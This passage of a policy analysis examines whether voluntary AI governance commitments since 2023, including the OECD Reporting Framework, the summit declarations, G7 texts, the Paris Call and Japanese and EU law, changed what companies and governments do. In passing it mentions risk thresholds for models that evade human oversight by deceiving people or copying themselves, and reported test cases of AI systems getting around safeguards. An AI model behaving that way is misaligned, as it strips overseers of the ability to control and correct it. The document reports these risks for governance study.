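Tick-boxes have their own drawback, since the same tick can stand for very different amounts of work. OpenAI reported in 2025 that more than 100 outside testers, speaking 45 languages between them, had looked for flaws in its GPT-4o model before release. A company that hired a consultant to look for flaws in its chatbot for an afternoon could tick the same box for independent testing. Counting ticks would miss this difference, though the written answers may show it.

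### Disclosure and changed practice

Even an accurate report can describe practices that a company already had, and none of the 39 questions in the first version of the questionnaire is about when a practice began. OpenAI's report includes some dates anyway, and they suggest that the questionnaire didn't prompt those practices. The tests of GPT-4o and the company's August 2024 agreements with the American and British AI safety institutes came before the framework opened in February 2025. Both came after the G7 published the code, so the code could in principle have influenced them, but OpenAI doesn't make that connection.

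Bogen and colleagues found that most organisations didn't clearly separate the governance practices they had already implemented from those they were planning or trying out, so some of the practices in the reports may not have existed yet. The organisations also rarely gave numbers. A company might describe its model testing at length without including an error rate or a test score, so readers couldn't judge whether the tests were any good.

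The participants' own accounts are more encouraging. Ema and colleagues interviewed staff from 11 of the first 19 organisations, seven of them Japanese and four American. Some interviewees had mostly reorganised public information, while others had to collect new information inside the company and write new documents. Many said the process helped the company internally, because answering the questions required different departments to work together and reach a shared understanding of how the company managed AI risks. Several Japanese companies also found this coordination difficult.

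This is the best evidence so far that reporting changes anything, and it is fairly believable because the claim is modest. Lawyers and engineers who have to write one answer together may well discover that each thought the other was responsible for something. But the evidence is thin. The interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes per company, and most interviewees had written the reports themselves, so they had reason to think the work worthwhile. They also spoke anonymously, so nobody can check whether a particular company fixed a particular problem.

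Bogen and colleagues also thought that the process could help companies clarify responsibilities and find gaps. Their survey, which received 110 responses, asked organisations that had reported whether the process had helped to change their internal policies, with yes, maybe and no as the possible answers. That is almost exactly the right question, but the published findings don't include a count of the answers. The count would have been small, since only 24 organisations had reported at the time. Bogen and colleagues warned that both companies and observers might come to see the reports as one more compliance task or as public relations.

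Companies that praise the framework in public tend to mention other advantages. In the OECD's 2025 press release, Amanda Craig of Microsoft said it could help by "streamlining the reporting process". Salesforce says in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that the framework can reduce fragmentation in AI governance and help companies compete. Both may be right, but neither benefit requires a company to build or test its AI differently.

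On this evidence, the Reporting Framework has probably led some companies to publish more and to organise their policies better, but there is little sign that it has affected the decisions that matter most for safety. None of these assessments names a company that delayed a release, added a test or tightened its security because of the code. That may be partly because the OECD and the outside researchers mainly studied what companies wrote.

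### What would settle the question

A before-and-after comparison would help most in establishing cause. Researchers could choose a practice the code asks for, such as publishing red-teaming results, and use dated documents to find out which companies did it before October 2023 and which began later. They would also need to look at companies that never reported. If Meta and xAI adopted the practice at about the same time as OpenAI and Google, the Reporting Framework is unlikely to be the reason. European law, customer demands, or the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit would be more likely explanations.

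Even this wouldn't prove that reporting changes what companies do, because companies decide for themselves whether to report, and those that do may have been about to improve anyway. Researchers could partly deal with this by asking for internal evidence, such as the minutes of a meeting where managers adopted a new policy after failing to answer one of the OECD's questions. One documented case would be stronger evidence than many general statements about internal benefits.

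It would be easier to start with the organisations that reported in both rounds, because their 2025 and 2026 reports already exist. However, the questionnaire changed between rounds, so it is hard to tell whether a new answer reflects a new practice or just a new question. Where the 2025 answer was only a link, there may be nothing left to compare. The OECD could avoid much of this trouble in future by asking each returning organisation what it has changed since its last report, and why.

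An outside audit could separately check whether the companies' answers are true. Auditors could pick a few claims from each report and ask for proof. If a company says it restricts access to its model weights, they could check who has access and whether the company keeps a log. If it says outsiders tested a model, they could talk to the testers. An audit wouldn't show why a company adopted a practice, so it couldn't replace a before-and-after study.

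Companies may not welcome this much scrutiny. When Ema and colleagues presented criteria for evaluating the reports and a sample ranking at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, some participants objected strongly. The researchers concluded that simple rankings could discourage companies from reporting, and that audits might work better outside the framework. Bogen and colleagues expected some companies to resist closer comparison if it would expose gaps in their practices.

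Requiring audits could drive companies away, because reporting is voluntary. The OECD could instead make audits optional and mark the audited reports as checked, which would give careful companies a way to stand out. A few checked reports from leading developers would be better evidence about the code than another 60 unchecked ones.

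## Do governments keep to what they signed? The summits and G7 meetings since 2023

Governments have mostly kept the Bletchley promises that called for meetings, research and reports. They have done much less to agree on how much risk is too much, or on what to do when a model reaches that point. Their language about catastrophic risk became more specific in 2024, almost vanished in 2025 and returned in the second half of 2026.

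| What governments said at Bletchley | What happened |
|---|---|
| They would meet again in 2024 | Kept: Seoul in May 2024, then Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026 |
| They would support an international network of research on frontier safety | Kept: a network of safety institutes began work in November 2024, without China |
| They would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks | Kept: two editions of the International AI Safety Report, though the United States did not back the second |
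| They would intensify cooperation on frontier risks and include more countries | Partly kept: more countries came, but the later summit texts dealt less with frontier risks |
| They would work on the broad range of AI risks through existing bodies | Kept, but almost any meeting at the OECD or the UN would count |
| They would make risk-based policies at home | Uneven: some passed laws and others did not |

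Most of the promises in the first three rows cost little. The safety institutes were more expensive because they need staff, computing power and access to models, but no government had promised to set one up.

### The institutes and their network

Britain presented its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley, and the United States announced one the same week. Japan followed in February 2024, and Canada and South Korea in November 2024. Also that month, these five countries, Australia, France, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco.

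In the network's first practical work, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model and compared their results. Later exercises covered AI agents and more languages. Comparing results is useful because small choices, such as how a tester phrases a question or how many attempts a model gets, can change a score. If two institutes get different results from the same test on the same model, neither can rely on the other's work.

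The institutes also carried out part of the plan for pre-release testing that ten countries and ten companies had discussed at Bletchley. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not yet given the British institute access to unreleased models. By the end of that year, the British and American institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published their findings. They needed the companies' consent because neither institute had a legal right to demand access.

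The institutes' names changed faster than their work. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also dropping "safety" from its name.

Governments have continued to give the network tasks. In their May 2026 declaration, G7 digital ministers planned talks with its members on making risk assessments easier to compare. The chair of their October meeting listed it among the bodies whose work the G7 could use, and the governments and companies behind the Paris Call of November 2026 hoped it would make test results more comparable across regions. Britain and Canada also renewed their own arrangement, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada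 renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Their institutes will share information on frontier risks but only explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, although they had already been in the same network for almost two years.

The Bletchley governments promised a network that would support research on frontier AI safety worldwide. The main gap in the network they built is the absence of China, which has the strongest AI developers outside the United States.

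### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, governments agreed to support a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 100 experts contributed to each full edition, and thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated advisers for the first. Between the two full editions, Bengio's team published two shorter updates because a yearly report was falling behind the technology.

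Governments have probably kept this promise better than any other. They wanted a shared understanding based on evidence, and officials in any country can now consult one document on what models can do and how well safeguards work. The report makes no policy recommendations, which makes it easier for governments with very different policies to support it.

Even so, the United States did not back the report's second edition. American researchers still took part, so the science probably suffered little. But the Bletchley governments wanted a shared understanding, and the government with the most influence over leading developers no longer endorsed the report. The report also depends on Britain, whose institute runs the report's secretariat.

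### What companies and ministers promised in Seoul

The Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May 2024 went further than Bletchley on frontier risk. The leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a separate statement, but China signed neither the declaration nor the statement.

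In the ministerial statement, governments addressed how dangerous a model has to be before someone must act, a question they had avoided at Bletchley. They planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their examples included a model that helps people make chemical or biological weapons, and one that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. They intended to develop proposals before the next summit, in France.

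Sixteen companies made more exact promises in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company would:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, as appropriate, during training
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless it could reduce them
- explain what it would do if a model came close to a threshold
- not develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below the thresholds
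- publish a safety framework covering all this by the French summit

These commitments fill a gap in the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, which sets no risk level at which a developer should withhold a model. But the companies set their own thresholds, so a careless company could set them high. The signatories included Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI and Mistral AI. China's Zhipu AI also accepted the text on severe risks, although the Chinese government signed nothing at the summit.

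METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies in March 2025, a month after the deadline. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI, whose policy was still a draft. All twelve were among the twenty Seoul signatories. The eight signatories not on METR's list included IBM, Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu AI.

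Sixty percent is a mixed result for a task that mainly required writing a document. It is still better than what the Bletchley Declaration achieved with companies, because the Seoul commitments specified what companies had to publish and by when, so METR could count how many did. Several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published such policies before Seoul, so not all twelve policies can be credited to the commitments.

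It is harder to judge whether companies follow their frameworks. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing safety information at the same time. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments. No one had the job of deciding who was right. The promise not to develop a model has also proved fragile. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards, partly because its competitors had made no similar pledge. A shared threshold could have reduced this kind of problem, but the governments never produced one.

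### Paris and New Delhi

The French government called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and focused it on jobs, access to AI, the environment and investment. About 60 signatories supported the final statement, including China, India, the EU and the African Union. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and took note of the voluntary commitments made there. They did not mention catastrophic risk, and the threshold proposals that ministers had planned for this summit did not appear.

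The United States and Britain declined to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. In his speech, Vice-President J. D. Vance warned against excessive regulation. The British government thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. A statement with more on frontier risk might have persuaded Britain to sign, but it would have made the United States even less likely to do so.

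India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 attracted the most support. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI through shared tools, skills and research, and all of its projects were voluntary. Leading companies promised to publish more data on how people use AI and to improve testing in different languages. These promises would help users in countries like India but do not concern severe risks.

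| Summit | Governments behind the main texts | Catastrophic risk | Testing | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Expected of developers; a smaller group planned state testing | None |
| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | "Severe" risks, with examples | Institutes to cooperate; companies to test before release | Governments to propose them; companies to set their own |
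| Paris, 2025 | About 60 signatories, without the United States and Britain | Absent | A reference to earlier commitments | Absent |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Nearly 90 signatories, including the United States, China and Britain | Absent | Companies to test in more languages | Absent |

Governments gave the widest support to declarations that required the least of them. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration at the same summit where Kratsios, its technology director, totally rejected global governance of AI. These positions were consistent because the declaration didn't establish any such governance.

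On a more generous reading, the later summits fulfilled the Bletchley governments' resolution to bring in more countries, since those with no frontier developer often have other priorities, such as access and skills. But the same governments had also promised to intensify their work on frontier risks, and by 2025 most of that work had moved from the summits to the institutes. The summit series continues, with Switzerland due to host in 2027.

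### How the G7's language changed

In June 2024, at a summit in Apulia, G7 leaders promised to step up efforts to make their approaches to AI governance interoperable, and supported the tools for monitoring the Hiroshima code. By the June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, their attention had moved to economic growth, and they made the adoption of AI by governments and businesses a priority. Goheen and van Nieuwstadt (2026), in *G7 France*, a book on the G7's work, count 150 commitments from that summit.

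The G7's focus had shifted by the ministers' declaration of December 2025. The ministers describe a guide to help small firms adopt AI, a catalogue of software that governments can share, and support for students to work on AI across borders (G7, 2025). They also praise the Reporting Framework. They use the word "interoperable" only about privacy technology. They do not mention frontier models, dangerous capabilities or loss of control, although the G7 had asked developers two years earlier to test for models that copy themselves.

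G7 governments did act on the growth agenda. Another chapter of *G7 France* finds substantial progress on AI readiness and competitiveness, and mentions an EU initiative to raise €200 billion in investment and a €24 million French guarantee fund for businesses investing in AI. Governments have their own economic reasons to keep such promises, so this doesn't tell us much about whether they would keep one that imposed costs on their own companies.

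In 2026 the wording began to change back. On 29 May the G7 digital ministers recognised that criminals and hostile groups could misuse AI for cyberattacks and to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They also mentioned design flaws and security vulnerabilities, but not loss of control, and wanted a "pro-innovation approach" to all the risks they named. They aimed to improve "mutual understanding and comparability" between differing national methods. This is a weaker aim than interoperability, because two regulators can compare their assessments and still each require their own.

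The US order that led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models came on 12 June, two weeks after the declaration. G7 leaders met at Evian from 15 to 17 June, and for the first time the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them in a working session, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026). Much of the discussion was about access. Leaders considered a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected countries or companies use advanced American models for cyber defence (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026).

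The leaders' published text is thin by comparison. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has one paragraph on frontier AI. In it, the leaders ask finance ministers and central banks to discuss the opportunities and risks further, and a group of cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate". Bitter thinks the substance of the Evian commitments made up for their small number, and cites an agreement among leaders on sharing data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing models. Bitter may be right if officials carry that out, but the published paragraph mostly gives existing groups topics to discuss.

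The chair's statement from the digital ministers' meeting of 20 October was the clearest on frontier risk since 2023. According to 春夏冬, it named unintended behaviour that could lead to "loss of control" and misuse for cyberattacks and weapons. The ministers discussed measures developers could take at every stage, including before release. The statement also called for a coordinated and convergent approach among G7 members.

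The convergence in that last phrase concerns how members understand and identify frontier risks and incidents, and how they share information about them, though the phrase sounds like a broader promise to align national rules. Shared definitions of an incident would help, because without them one country's warning may mean little to another. Each government would still be free to require whatever it likes of developers.

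This is also one government's account of a meeting, like the chair's summary at Bletchley, so it is only weak evidence that the United States accepted every sentence. A high-level group was only one of several options in it. A month earlier, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had gone further and talked to G7 counterparts about setting up an international organisation for AI safety, according to *Minister says he’s working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (Karadeglija, 2026).

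There is a practical case for the high-level group. Four G7 groups already deal with parts of the problem: one on digital policy, one of cybersecurity agencies, one of financial regulators' cyber experts, and one that reports to foreign ministries. If a new model could break into banks, all four would have reason to respond, but none would be in charge. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, so an administration that dislikes international bodies will have a large say in whether the group is created.

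### The calls of autumn 2026

Leaders from 21 countries and the European Commission didn't wait for the G7. On 21 September they issued a joint appeal, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They pointed to recent cases of AI systems getting around safeguards in tests and exploiting vulnerabilities. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they wanted mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) adds that they also sought shared incident reporting and that the body could have UN backing.

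The call for testing to be mandatory goes beyond anything in the earlier summit texts, but it doesn't itself create a requirement. The signatories could require testing in their own countries at once, and a government that signed but passed no such rule could be criticized for not doing what it had called for.

France was not among the first signatories, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later it hosted its own initiative, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Others could still sign. By the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*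 (2026) listed nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but only nine companies, without Japan's Sakana AI.

In the Élysée's version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), signatories see an urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". The Canadian version leaves out verification. One version may simply be an early draft that someone forgot to update, but verification is what the voluntary texts since 2023 have lacked.

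The Paris Call makes some firmer promises than its predecessors. Developers commit to build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, to disclose known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments commit to offer whistleblowers secure channels. Together, the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. They also agree to set up a public repository for these results, and an outsider could check in a year whether it exists.

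They also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This adds a political promise to the legal duty in countries with demanding standards, but has no effect where there are none. The text sets no deadlines and no shared limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks teeth. It is weaker on thresholds than the 2024 Seoul commitments, which the signatories cite as groundwork.

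Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta, although both companies had signed in Seoul. The list of companies that signed closely matches the guest list at Evian, where ABC News named nine developers, at least one from each G7 country. All of them except Google DeepMind signed the Paris Call. France apparently had more success keeping its June guests together than bringing in the other large developers.

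The United Nations has the widest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel's work overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, which many of the same governments already support. In November 2026 Guterres called for a global framework within a year. That would need much more from governments than a dialogue does, including independent oversight, and he can't require them to agree.

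Britain wants to use the G20 instead. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and will seek a Manchester Compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026).

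The G20 is a sensible forum in one respect, since the United States, China and India all belong to it. But it normally works by consensus, so each of them could weaken or block the text. Almost any government could accept the principle that humans must stay in control. Governments would find it much harder to agree on who checks a company's claim to be in control of its model. Britain's own institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If that is right, no company can yet show that its future models would meet the compact's main principle.

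### Changes of government

Several Bletchley signatories have changed governments since signing. This is a fairly good test of whether commitments last, because a new leader didn't sign the declaration and has less reason to defend it.

The Trump administration declined to sign the Paris summit statement, withheld its support from the second safety report and voted against the UN's panel. It kept the American AI safety institute under another name and in the international network. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that outlined a framework for overseeing advanced AI, as ABC News reported. The administration dropped the Biden government's language and much of its diplomacy, but kept the ability to test models.

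Britain's record is less dramatic. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government hosted Bletchley, Keir Starmer's Labour government declined to sign in Paris, and Burnham's government now wants a global agreement. All three kept the institute. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) confirms that Burnham joined the Paris Call meeting, and Britain was on the Dutch list of signatories the next day. Canada has kept its institute under a new prime minister. Japan has changed prime minister more than once since Kishida but still promotes the Hiroshima process. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026) reports that a Japanese minister in Paris urged the G7 to bring more developing countries into the Friends Group.

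So the institutions have generally lasted longer than the declarations' wording. An institute has staff, a budget and skills that ministers need when they are worried about a new model. Once the officials who drafted a declaration move on, no one is left to defend its wording. The network and the safety report may also have made it easier for governments to return to frontier risk in 2026, since they didn't have to start again.

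It is much less clear that the institutions survived because of the Bletchley Declaration. Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up months before the summit. The American government may have kept its institute simply because models were becoming a danger to national security. The renewed interest in 2026 fits this explanation well, since it followed a year of rapid progress in AI's cyber abilities. Fear of the technology could have produced most of the same result without the declaration.

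Internal government documents would help separate the two explanations. If officials defended an institute's budget by citing an international promise, and ministers accepted the argument, the promise mattered. Budgets and staff numbers before and after each change of government would show whether an institute survived only in name. For the testing plans, the most useful evidence would be a dated list of the models each institute examined before release, noting any that the developer delayed or changed as a result.

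The most convincing evidence that governments keep to what they signed would be a case where doing so had a commercial cost. This would happen if an institute found that a model from its own country's leading developer was dangerous, and the government warned its partners before the developer had fixed it. The Paris Call signatories have promised to work on alerts of this kind but have not yet agreed which incidents would warrant one.

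## Have the declarations shaped national AI law?

Official texts in Japan and the European Union clearly draw on the 2023 declarations. Japan's national AI guideline names the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, and one passage of the EU's AI Act repeats phrases from both the Hiroshima and Bletchley texts. For the United States, Canada, Britain, South Korea and China, the evidence of influence is weak or suggests that national policies shaped the declarations instead. Even in Japan and the EU, the declarations seem to have affected particular passages more than the decision to legislate.

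### Four tests of influence

The easiest test of influence is timing, since a law can only have drawn on the declarations if its drafters wrote the relevant part after October 2023. Most AI laws pass this test because they are recent. But a parliament may adopt an article in 2024 that officials drafted in 2021, so the drafting date matters more than the date of the final vote.

A citation in the law itself, or in a document where the drafters explain their thinking, is better evidence. But governments sometimes cite an international text to lend respectability to a decision they have already made, so a citation shows that the drafters knew the text but not that they changed anything because of it.

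Shared wording can be even stronger evidence that a declaration shaped a law, if the phrase or structure appears in no earlier source. "Transparency" and "accountability" don't count, because both were already in the OECD's 2019 principles. An odd expression, a long list in the same order or a repeated mistake is much more convincing.

The last test is whether the law would probably have been different without the declaration. This test matters most but is the hardest to apply, because nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. Drafts from before and after October 2023 provide some evidence, as do records of what the drafters were already planning.

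If a national law resembles a declaration, that is weak evidence that the declaration shaped it. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of the lists governments publish of their own AI systems, explains that policies can spread through learning, competition, coercion or shared professional norms. But similar texts may also arise because governments face the same administrative problems, follow norms that are already widespread, or have few words for describing AI.

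The release of ChatGPT is an obvious common cause, since it gave G7 ministers and national legislators the same reason to act at about the same time. If two of them then asked developers to report incidents, they may have been reacting to the same product rather than copying each other.

Influence from national policy on the declarations is harder to spot. A national rule may match the Code of Conduct because the G7's drafters borrowed from that country's existing policy.

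The tests can also miss real influence. A minister might read the code, find it too weak and write something quite different, leaving no shared wording. So a poor result fails to show influence but does not rule it out.

### Where the code's list of risks came from

In July 2023, seven American AI companies made eight voluntary pledges to the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets them out, along with five areas of risk that the companies would test for. The G7 published its own list in the Hiroshima code three months later.

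| Risk | Company pledges, July 2023 | Code of Conduct, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Systems that "lower barriers to entry" for developing or using biological, chemical or radiological weapons | The same phrase, with nuclear weapons and "non-state actors" added |
| Cyberattacks | "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | The same phrase |
| Physical control | "the capacity to control physical systems" | The same phrase, with critical infrastructure added |
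| Self-copying | Models that "self-replicate" | Nearly the same, with models that train other models added |
| Social harm | Bias and discrimination | The same, with breaches of privacy and other law added |
| Democracy | Not listed | Threats to democratic values and human rights |
| Chain reactions | Not listed | Events that could affect "an entire city" |

Both texts list the five shared risks in the same order. The G7 also kept, almost word for word, the companies' remark that dangerous cyber capabilities can have defensive uses.

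The borrowing goes well beyond this list. Each of the eight pledges has a counterpart among the code's eleven actions. In both texts, companies should guard against insider threats as carefully as they guard their most valuable trade secrets, and watermark data "need not include" information about the user. On watermark data, the G7's final version was closer to the American text than its October draft. Only the code's three actions on risk management policies, technical standards and training data have no pledge of their own.

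In the July document, the White House promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". By September, eight more companies had joined. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the administration had consulted 20 governments while developing the pledges, including all six of the other G7 countries. It saw the pledges as complementing the Hiroshima process.

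The Hiroshima process may have had some influence on the pledges, since it began in May and American officials took part in it. But the topics that G7 leaders suggested in May did not include models that copy themselves, so it is much more likely that the G7 took this part of the code from the pledges.

An American statute that required red-teaming and protection against insider threats would closely resemble the Hiroshima code even if its drafters had never read it. The G7's additions, such as its references to chain reactions and models that train other models, are better evidence of the code's influence on a law because they are not in the pledges.

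### Japan

Japan has the clearest record of citing the Hiroshima texts. In April 2024, four months after the G7 finished its policy framework, two Japanese ministries, MIC and METI, published voluntary guidelines for businesses that develop, provide or use AI. The current version, *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), has a separate section on the Hiroshima principles.

In February 2025, two Japanese government advisory panels made the case for the legislation that followed. Their interim report, *中間とりまとめ* (AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, 2025), was based on seven meetings and on evidence from 15 researchers, companies and other witnesses. The panels wrote that they had worked in the spirit of the Hiroshima process. They recommended a state guideline conforming to it and a law that would let the government ask companies for information.

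Japan's Diet passed the AI Act on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. The Act directs the government to prepare guidelines in line with international norms, according to the Cabinet Office (内閣府) summary *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025). According to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), the Act has 28 articles and no penalties, and only one article is really addressed to businesses. That article requires them to cooperate with government measures.

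The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025), which the government published in December, advises businesses to make use of "international norms". A footnote gives the Hiroshima code and the G7's principles for all AI actors as examples. Another footnote recommends the OECD's Reporting Framework as a way to manage AI risks. There is therefore a documented path from the G7 texts to the panels' report, the Act and the guideline.

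Japan also borrowed some of the G7's wording. In the Hiroshima principles, the G7 supported "appropriate transparency of training datasets", and the panels repeated this in Japanese as something the guideline should consider. The guideline then asked developers to display the information, such as websites, on which an AI system's answers rely, and to respond as far as possible when people ask about training data. Japanese publishers and artists would probably have wanted this even without the G7's statement.

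The guideline's structure, however, is Japanese and does not follow the eleven Hiroshima actions. Its ten main elements, which include human-centricity, fairness, fair competition and AI literacy, cover the same subjects as the 2024 business guidelines. The guideline attributes the principles behind them to a text the Japanese government adopted in 2019.

The hardest question is whether Japan would have written a different law without the Hiroshima process. Japan led that process, so when its officials cite the code they are partly citing their own work. Japan was also writing AI guidelines long before 2023. Teramura and Iida's timeline includes Japanese guidelines for AI research from 2017 and the 2019 principles. Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, links Japan's preference for soft law to its culture and social background. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's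 *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, one of the Act's basic principles is that Japan should lead the making of international AI norms. That aim gives the government good reason to mention the norms it has already led.

The advisory panels also had domestic reasons for wanting a law. They quoted surveys in which only 13 percent of Japanese respondents thought existing law was enough to use AI safely, and 77 percent thought AI needed regulation. They were also concerned that Japan was falling behind, since only 9 percent of individuals had used generative AI, compared with 46 percent in the United States and 56 percent in China. The panels hoped a clear framework would make people more willing to use the technology.

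The Hiroshima process had a modest influence on the content of Japan's AI rules. Without it, Japan would probably still have passed a light law backed by voluntary guidelines. The "international norms" in the law would have been the OECD principles, and the guidelines might have included less on training data.

The current plan to amend the Act would go much further. A working group of seven experts was due to hold its first meeting on 28 October 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026). Its task is to address how high-performance AI could endanger lives if people misuse it or it behaves unexpectedly.

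Japan's existing AI law lets the state only investigate, guide and advise. On 11 November a government working group discussed a draft that would require safety measures for AI above a certain level of performance and let the government issue orders backed by penalties (日本時事新聞, *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案*, 2026). A week later an outline applied these duties to providers of systems that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar terrorism. The rules would cover foreign companies, and only companies that failed to report or disobeyed an order would face penalties (日本時事新聞, *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象*, 2026). On 27 November a government panel outlined a draft bill (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties*, 2026).

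The timing suggests that changes in what AI models can do, rather than the Hiroshima process, prompted the possible move to binding duties. In February 2025 the advisory panels matched each AI risk with the existing laws that dealt with it. They listed none for the risk that humans lose control of a very capable system, and they left weapons and cyberattacks for ministries to consider further. The Hiroshima code already covered weapons and cyberattacks, but it did not lead the panels to propose penalties. Model capabilities were the main thing that had changed by late 2026. Supporters of the Hiroshima process could still present the outcome as confirming their theory, since a voluntary text led to guidelines and now perhaps to binding duties.

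### The European Union

Most of the EU's AI Act is older than the declarations. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, with bans on some uses of AI and strict duties for "high-risk" systems. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many purposes. Negotiators reached a political deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

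The declarations could therefore have influenced only what the negotiators settled late, mainly the rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The negotiators finished less than six weeks after Bletchley, when both declarations were available.

EU lawmakers evidently used the declarations when drafting the AI Act. Recital 110, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles, lists the risks to which "international approaches" had drawn attention. It begins with misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase from the Bletchley Declaration. It then lists the risks in the G7's Hiroshima Code of Conduct, in the same order. These include models that train other models and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, both of which the G7 had added to the American pledges.

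The recital even repeats a punctuation mistake from the G7 code. The American pledges refer to weapons "development, design, acquisition, or use", but the code and the recital both omit the comma after "design". This is hard to explain unless the EU's drafters copied the G7 text. Some phrases that American companies had agreed with the White House in July 2023 were thus in European legislation a year later.

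The declarations certainly influenced the EU's AI Act, but only narrowly. A recital creates no duty, although courts and officials can use it to interpret the articles that do. The articles on systemic risk require developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. All of these requirements have parallels in the Hiroshima code, but Parliament's June 2023 text already included duties for developers of foundation models to test them and reduce foreseeable risks. The EU would almost certainly have regulated these models without the declarations, perhaps with a different list of risks.

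The other link is in Article 56, which requires the EU's AI Office to encourage codes of practice, "taking into account international approaches". The article doesn't name any, so drafters could comply by consulting the Hiroshima code, an ISO standard or the work of the AI safety institutes.

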